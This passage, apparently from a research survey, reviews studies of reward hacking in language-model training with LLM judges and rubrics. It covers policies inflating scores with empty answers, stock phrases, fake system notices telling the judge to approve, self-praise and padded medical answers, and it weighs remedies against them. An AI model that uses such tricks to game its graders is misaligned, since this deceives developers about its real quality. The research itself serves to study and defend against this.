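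*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models got about 72% of the facts right but less than 40% of the legal reasoning, and their professional tone could hide serious errors in logic. A language model's grades differed substantially from those given by people.

Developers can correct a judge's average scores with a sample of human labels. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is testing, no such correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

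### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a policy trains on the verdicts of a reference-free judge. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset, then judged them. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones to the same question and trained the policy on the pairs by preference optimisation. Each run had two rounds. A program then checked the policy's answers to 1,319 other questions against an answer key that the judge never saw.

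Across three training runs, the judge's average pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20, so all of the rise was reward inflation. But more than two thirds of the final gap between pass rate and accuracy existed before training, when the judge passed 72% of answers and only 21% were right.

The policy was also the judge, so training might have made the judge more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the answers to 128 of the test questions. Its false-positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training, so added length doesn't explain the change. When the answer key supplied the reward instead, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

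Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers afterward. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% before training and 57% after, and Gemma-3-12B went from 76% to 92%. Zhou then combined these two with Qwen3-4B and counted an answer as accepted only if all three judges accepted it. This ensemble still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run, and 65% on average over three runs. In the 55% run, Llama alone accepted 57%, so the other two judges rejected very few of the wrong answers that Llama accepted. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the ensemble would have accepted about 47% in that run.

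Using the ensemble as the training reward didn't help either. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't improve.

The result partly depends on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. In the three inflated runs, the answers also became longer, unlike Qwen's, so length may have contributed to the inflation.

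### How large the gap can get

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, and let $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ be the shares of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. The judge passes $a(1-\rho^-) + (1-a)\rho^+$ of all answers. Subtracting $a$ gives the gap between pass rate and accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\rho^+ - a\,\rho^- \;\le\; 1-a$$

After training, the Qwen policy got about 20% of answers right, so the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's true accuracy could be at most 0.80. In one run the judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers and rejected about 3.5% of the right ones, which gives a gap of 0.72.

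The bound holds because a judge can't pass more than 100% of answers, and it helps identify where inflation can be large. Accuracy was so low in the main experiment because Zhou had switched off the policy's reasoning. When the policy reasoned normally on a similar set of problems, it started at 84% accuracy and ended with a gap of only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, accuracy started at 89% and the judge ended by passing slightly fewer answers than were true.

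Low accuracy allows a large gap but doesn't guarantee one. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers, it accepted only 13% of the wrong ones at the start, and training inflated its scores less. The danger is greatest when a policy is usually wrong and its judge is lenient. This may well happen on hard tasks, where developers have the most to gain from further training.

### Making the judge answer first

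Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem before scoring the answer and to reject the answer if uncertain. On the 128-question subset, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The policy's answer stayed in the prompt throughout. With this change, the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, or about one of the roughly 90 in the subset.

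In a larger test on all 1,319 questions, the judge solved each problem before seeing the policy's answer. It accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

The reason is simple. If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate. With $s$ as the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong,

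$$\rho^+ \le 1 - s$$

Qwen3-4B was told to solve each problem before judging the answer. It could solve about 93% of the problems when allowed to reason, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 0.07 if it had solved them independently. The rate was 0.719, ten times that, so it wasn't doing so. Zhou concludes that seeing the policy's answer had influenced it. Krumdick and colleagues' judges did badly on questions they couldn't answer, whereas this one accepted wrong answers even though it could solve most of the problems.

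The judge had to solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and its verdict served as the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented inflated scores, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat. This is weak evidence about how much such a reward can improve a policy, because even training with the answer key as the reward had raised accuracy by only about 3 points.

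The method takes more compute because the judge must solve the problem. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the one that solved the problem first could write 2,048 and had reasoning switched on. The limit for code was 24,576. Some of the benefit in the Gemma experiment may therefore come from extra reasoning, and a fairer test would give both judges the same limit. A developer could reduce the compute by having the judge solve each question once, without seeing any answer, and reuse that solution to grade the whole group of answers.

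Having a judge write its own solution first helps only if that solution is usually right. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and, without any training, selected the ones that a judge preferred. With the same 1.7-billion-parameter model as judge, the gap between the judge's pass rate for the selected programs and the share that passed hidden tests was 0.59. Making the judge commit to a solution first raised the gap to 0.64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The same change reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than 0.23.

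Having the judge commit to an answer first also works less well if the judge and policy tend to make the same mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found that similar models do. The method also needs a final answer that can be compared, which essays and advice don't have. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this for future work.

### Empty answers that pass despite a reference

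A judge that has a reference answer should only have to compare two results. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which this failed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and nearly all of them were stock phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them. On 5,000 new questions, the judge marked about 90% of these empty answers as correct.

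The researchers then tested ten responses with no content, some of them only punctuation, on five sets of questions with reference answers. Llama-3-70B accepted them 81% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 67% of the time. The rates were lower for GPT-4o (15%), Claude Sonnet 4 (12%) and o1 (6%). Newer judges may do better. An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem, since Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people when it graded normal answers.

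Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges may solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the policy's answer. In support of this idea, removing the question from the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on GSM8K from 88% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. Asking Qwen2.5-7B for reasoning and taking a majority vote over five verdicts raised its false-positive rate on GSM8K from 13% to 88%. Solving the problem may therefore help a judge only if the final comparison includes the policy's answer.

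To make judges reject these responses, the researchers added 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 graded answers. Judges fine-tuned on this data accepted less than 1% of the contentless responses on average, even though the test phrases weren't in the added data. Their agreement with people on normal answers remained high.

Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy with the new judges, but Gupta and Joshi summarise a study that did, using a similar method. Retraining the judge reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search found other responses with no content that the retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time. Retraining therefore seems to protect mainly against known tricks and close variations.

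### Which way checkers and judges err

Programs that compare a final answer with a key usually make the opposite mistake and reject right answers. For example, they may not recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but they rejected about 14% of right answers on average. They rejected more of the right answers when stronger models wrote them, partly because those models solved harder problems with more complicated results.

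Language-model judges more often err by accepting wrong answers, but not always. Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for mathematics, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on legal answers with those of people who had the official answers:

| Grader and task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model judge, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% |
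| AceMath-7B-RM (a reward model), mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Language-model judge, questions about statutes | 3.2% | 15.0% |

The legal judge was strict about answers that were consistent with the facts but left out detail. AceMath's 2.0% may be too favourable because the researchers made its wrong answers by corrupting answers, and such errors may be easier to catch than a policy's own.

The share of rewarded answers that are wrong depends on how often the policy is wrong. If the mathematics judge in the table grades a policy that answers 20% of problems correctly, it accepts correct answers amounting to 16.8% of the total ($0.2 \times 0.838$) and wrong answers amounting to 26.9% ($0.8 \times 0.336$), so about 62% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If the policy were correct 80% of the time, only about 9% of the rewarded answers would be wrong. The rule-based checker would reward no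 wrong answers in either case.

A checker that is itself a program can still be lenient. Tests for computer code often accept faulty programs because they cover too few cases. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker errs toward accepting or rejecting depends on what it examines and who wrote it. They also cite a code-generation experiment in which accepting wrong programs did somewhat more harm than rejecting right ones, even though both kinds of error weakened the average signal equally.

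One compromise is to run the rule-based checker first and use a language model to check only the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and raised its average score on mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%, with about 26% more training time. The language model can restore right answers that the rule-based checker missed, but it can also accept wrong ones. Fine-tuning the language model to verify answers made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the policy trained with it reached only 55.6% because the policy had learned to exploit the verifier's remaining errors.

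## Rubric scores that rise while quality does not

Medical advice and essays have no final answer for a judge to compare with its own. A rubric gives the judge smaller questions instead, such as whether an answer mentions a certain symptom or tells the user when to see a doctor. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the weighted share of criteria met:

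$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks criterion $j$ as met and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind. An answer that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall, but misses the other two criteria, earns 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. An answer that misses the essential criterion and meets the other three also earns 0.66.

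Researchers expected rubrics to be harder to exploit than one overall score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that hacking often arises because a single number compresses a complicated goal, and that explicit criteria leave fewer loopholes. Developers can also read a rubric's verdicts one by one. In an encouraging early result, Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric helped judges of every size pick a good medical answer over a deliberately worsened one, and helped small judges most.

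Their best policy also scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench than one trained on a plain 1–10 score. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the test, so some of the gain may come from fitting the answers to GPT-4o-mini's grading. A 7% relative gain on a multiple-choice science test is smaller but doesn't have this problem.

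### Criteria credited in error

Wang and colleagues studied rubric hacking by planting biases in judges, while *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary judges with their own errors. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric from the RubricHub collection. In each field, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the policies' answers with the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

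To see what training was teaching, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

$N$ is 1 if the training judge marks a criterion as met now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members mark it as not met. The sums cover every criterion for 300 test prompts. If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members mark four of them as not met, the rate is 40%.

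| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies did no better. With the weak judge in medicine, the rate for models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The 65% rate ignores credit the policy already had, so it doesn't mean that most of the policy's total credit is undeserved. Even with the weak judge, much of the early improvement was real. The panel's average score in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450 while the weak judge's score kept rising. HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar path, rising from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and falling to 27.7% at step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge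 ended at 31.6%.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each field, using an accuracy measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally. The panel members scored 79–81, gpt-oss-120b 80, and GPT-4o-mini 75–76. The panel is therefore a better standard for checking the weak judge than the strong one. Gupta and Joshi caution that these results, like several others in the field, come from a single run per setting.

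### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

The researchers had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the judge had made. A rubric from the same collection, reproduced in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), helps illustrate these mistakes. Its question is at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The answers in the last column are made up.

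| Mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that a judge might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Less common after age 5 and very rare after 7 | "It is less common after age 5." |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Declines after about 5 because of ligament and bone development | "It declines after about age 5." |
| Matching the topic too loosely | 29.4% | Most common between ages 2 and 3 | "Toddlers are most at risk." |

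Judges marked criteria as met for partial answers, even though the grading prompt required an answer to satisfy every part of a criterion. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a cruder error, in which the judge gives a high score to empty assurances or general safety advice when all the required content is missing.

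### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the model it started from. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, out of seven, show where the trained policy lost ground:

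| Rating without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The prompt for these ratings may have contributed to the reversal, because it instructed the judges to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but a different prompt might have produced a smaller drop. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

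Mahmoud and colleagues think this happens because rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

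The nursemaid's elbow rubric shows how this lengthens answers. One sentence would answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Two reward a brief answer that keeps to the age range. Others reward a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two medical synonyms that each appear at least twice. A policy can score higher by adding all of this and losing the credit for brevity, even if the judge has no length bias.

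Longer answers also contain more claims, some of them false. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has one error on average and an answer with 60 has three. The extra claims can earn credit, while a yes/no criterion against false statements deducts the same amount for three errors as for one. Average answer length in the medical run rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the "contain this" criteria tended to have more false claims but not a higher error rate. These correlations don't prove that the rubric's emphasis on content caused the decline.

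Adding the missing criteria is difficult. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) includes a comparison method that adds two general criteria to every rubric: every part of the answer must be necessary, and every claim must be correct. Criteria this broad bring back some of the problems of an overall score, and the second works only if the judge can distinguish true claims from false ones.

A rubric also stops helping once the policy meets every criterion. In *OPD Before RL*, after 600 steps of one run, all eight answers in 41.2% of groups received full rubric credit. Within those groups, only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, could distinguish the answers.

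### Missing criteria or the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal with different models but attributed it to the weighted sum. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that the user needs emergency care. During training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

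The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and had the judge score them again. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording the answer changed it. A policy that can't reliably make the right decision can therefore gain reward more easily in other ways, such as naming extra items.

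They then changed how the criteria were combined, without changing their wording:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Changing the weighted sum recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This is good evidence that the sum contributes, but missing criteria could explain much of the rest. The paper's method combines groups of criteria with conditions, such as delaying urgent care, that cancel a group's credit. It reached 36.8, and removing those conditions lowered the score by only 2.3 points, so adding a few penalties didn't solve the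 problem.

The effect also depends on the task. Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Judges without a rubric can reach opposite conclusions about whether training helped. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2%.

### A stopping signal without a judge

Running a panel throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those answers with the rubric in the prompt ($\ell_{\text{with}}$) and without it ($\ell_{\text{without}}$):

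$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big)$$

The gap is normally negative because the answers are more predictable given the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it. This works only if the policy can already follow a rubric well. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric, about twice the highest score the weak-judge policy reached without it.

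In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score was highest at or near the end of the runs, so it did not show when the panel's score had peaked. Using the gap to decide when to stop training brought only a modest gain, though. Across three sizes of policy trained on medical prompts with the weak judge, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping when the weak judge's score peaked.

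The gap also can't show what the rubric leaves out, because it measures how closely the policy's answers match answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept improving until the end, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Dropping criteria at random

In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues remove a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step, usually about 30% or 50%, and compute the reward from the rest. The same remaining criteria apply to every answer in a GRPO group, so the scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as adding a standard heading, earns credit only some of the time.

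They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge on separate test questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold scores were:

| Field and share dropped | Highest score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medicine, about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
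| Science, none | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science, about 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. In science, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who could identify the best checkpoint and stop there would gain little from the method. In medicine, dropping about 60% of the criteria gave an average of 27.7%, slightly worse than dropping none.

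Yang and colleagues offer an intuition, not an established explanation, for why dropout doesn't prevent hacking. If each criterion has the same chance $f$ of removal, the expected difference in weighted points between two answers is multiplied by $1-f$, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely cancels this change of scale. Dropout therefore leaves the average direction of training much the same and adds noise, most of all when an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion. Dropout also can't supply a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar point about methods that act during training, and proposes repairing the rubric before training starts.

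Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout further. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit. It raised average gold scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points more than ordinary dropout did.

Most of these comparisons rest on one run per setting, but results can vary between runs. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with ordinary 50% dropout, and its average gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. It had scored 23.2% without dropout, so the second run showed no benefit. The 2.8-point gain for Block Dropout comes from comparing its later run with the weaker ordinary-dropout run. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored 26.2% and Block Dropout scored 25.1%.

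## How training finds a bias and amplifies it

A bias in the judge affects training only once the policy writes an answer that benefits from it. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers end with a sentence praising the answer, and the judge scores these slightly higher than they deserve. They will tend to score above the mean of their GRPO groups, so training makes such endings more likely. At the next step, a few more answers end this way, the judge overrates those too, and training makes the endings more likely again. This doesn't require any knowledge of the judge or intent to mislead it. As Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

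A small calculation suggests why this growth is slow at first and then fast. Imagine a policy that picks each answer from a fixed list of patterns. Let $p$ be the share of answers with the favoured pattern, $A$ the pattern's average advantage and $\eta$ the step size. While $p$ is small, an ordinary gradient step changes it by about

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, A\, p^2$$

One factor of $p$ appears because training can reinforce the pattern only when the policy writes it. The other appears because the same increase in log-probability raises the probability of a common pattern by more than that of a rare one. If $A$ stays constant, the pattern grows from 4% to 8% in half the time it takes to grow from 2% to 4%, and a pattern that starts at 1% takes twice as long to spread as one that starts at 2%. Real policies don't follow this exactly, because learning one phrase also changes the probability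 of related phrases.

### Which pattern comes first

Training can't reinforce a pattern that the policy never writes or that the judge never accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure. It multiplies the policy's propensity to write a pattern, $\hat p$, by the judge's false-positive rate for it. With $N$ answers per training step,

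$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

is the expected number of answers per step that show the pattern and earn an undeserved reward.

For example, in a run with 256 answers per step, the policy claims in 2% of answers that an advanced algorithm has confirmed the answer. The judge accepts 61% of these, which gives 3.1 rewarded answers per step. In another 1%, the policy claims that a proof exists without giving one, and the judge accepts 90%, which gives 2.3 per step. Based on exposure, training should therefore exploit the claim of authority first, even though the judge accepts the claim of proof more often.

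To test such predictions, Lyu and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They gave the judges a reference answer to each problem. They also chose 14 kinds of empty answer that judges sometimes accept, such as a lone "{", random characters, the words "Thought process:" and a fake system notice telling the judge to approve.

The policy almost never wrote any of these on its own (19 of 174,760 sampled answers), so the researchers raised the propensities by fine-tuning. They trained the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with empty ones. They made three versions of the policy, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and rotated the shares so that every pattern had each share once. A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern was the same in all three versions while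 the pattern's propensity changed, so the researchers could separate their effects.

The researchers recorded each pattern's exposure and then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each, with seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that contained the pattern, were wrong and still passed the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. At least one pattern met this threshold in 12 runs. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs. It had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of them and the highest propensity in 2.

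The false-positive rate does better at the looser task of separating exploited patterns from ignored ones. In the 24 core runs, exposure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen ignored one 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate does so 94% of the time. A developer who tests only the judge will therefore get a reasonable list of patterns that might be exploited, but a poor idea of which will come first.

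Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. The first exploitation came after a number of steps roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure, so doubling the exposure halved the wait. This is what we would expect from the simple model above.

The main runs were artificial in that empty answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs, two for each of three pairs of patterns, in which the two patterns together made up only 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with either the false-positive rate or the propensity. The ranges cover the two runs for each pair:

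| Judge | Pattern | Measured propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | Yes |
| | Claim of proof | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A lone "{" | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | Yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of proof | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | Yes |
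| | Fake system notice | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | No |

The first pair of patterns is the one in the worked example. The 2% and 1% there are how often the two patterns appeared in the fine-tuning data, and the policy wrote the second pattern less often than it appeared in that data. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs. Exploitation began within the predicted range of steps each time, but always earlier than the central estimate.

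The study provides good evidence about which known pattern will dominate once a policy sometimes writes it, but less about how a policy comes to write a new one, since no exploitation occurred in three control runs without planted patterns. The study also used one small policy, and the 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of it.

Training can also find an exploitable pattern that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly into empty answers that took over within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random seed, so whether a policy finds such a pattern may depend partly on which rare answers it happens to sample.

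### Why hard prompts carry more risk

Lyu and colleagues split their problems into hard ones, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. They compared twelve pairs of training runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in whether they used the hard or the easy problems. In seven pairs, the policy trained on hard problems exploited a pattern and the one trained on easy problems did not, and the reverse never happened.

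GRPO's advantage formula helps explain this. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer has the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

A lone accepted answer gets 2.47, while each of six accepted answers gets 0.54. (Lyu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which makes these figures slightly smaller than the earlier GRPO formula would give.) On a hard problem, an empty answer that is accepted is often the only accepted answer in its group.

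The pattern also has to earn more than the average answer, because training discourages it whenever the judge rejects it. Its average advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones. At those rates, a pattern with a false-positive rate of 61% has an average advantage of 0.98 on hard problems and −0.06 on easy ones, so training slightly discourages it on easy problems. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4, well above those of many exploited patterns, but didn't spread.

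Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, wouldn't remove the difference. An accepted answer would still get an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and less than 0.4 on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole result, although the judges accepted empty answers equally often on both sets.

### Takeovers, patches and accurate judges

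Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't predict what happens after the first pattern has spread. In the earlier example, the judge accepts one pattern 61% of the time and another 90% of the time. Once the 61% pattern fills nearly every group, the average acceptance rate approaches 61%, and that pattern no longer has an advantage. The 90% pattern is then well above average and will grow if the policy still writes it.

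In four of the six low-share runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the lower false-positive rate. In three of these, the pattern with the higher rate began to spread 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. In the fourth, the policy had stopped producing the higher-rate pattern, so the first one remained. A developer who inspects only the final policy could therefore misjudge how the hacking began.

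Blocking one pattern may not help for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected a chosen pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that had dominated originally. Another pattern replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the pattern that had dominated originally did so again.

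Exposure correctly predicted the winning pattern in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge already accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

The study also shows that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its safety as a reward. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fine-tuned to check answers. It was more accurate than the original on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% vs. 93.3%), but it was also more likely to accept a lone "{" (63% of problems vs. 13%) or "Thought process:" (61% vs. 37%). On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

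A larger or newer judge isn't necessarily safer either. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems with its built-in reasoning switched off. The smallest judge, xVerify-0.5B, accepted each empty answer on at most 0.4% of problems and was never exploited during training.

### Planted biases in a rubric judge

Empty answers are an extreme case, because most biases concern features that good answers can also have. Wang and colleagues used CHERRL, their test environment with the 0.5-point bonus, to plant four such biases: towards particular words, a fixed three-part format, a warm tone and self-praise. They tested each bias on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions from HealthBench, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

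Training exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were a warm tone in instruction-following and the three-part format in medical answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy wrote these too rarely. They date the onset of hacking from the point at which two signs appear together. The gap between the reward and the clean score has widened, and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers. (They also use these dates to test an automatic detector that reads training logs.)

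| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Score on related test | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction-following:** untrained | – | – | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| No planted bias | – | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
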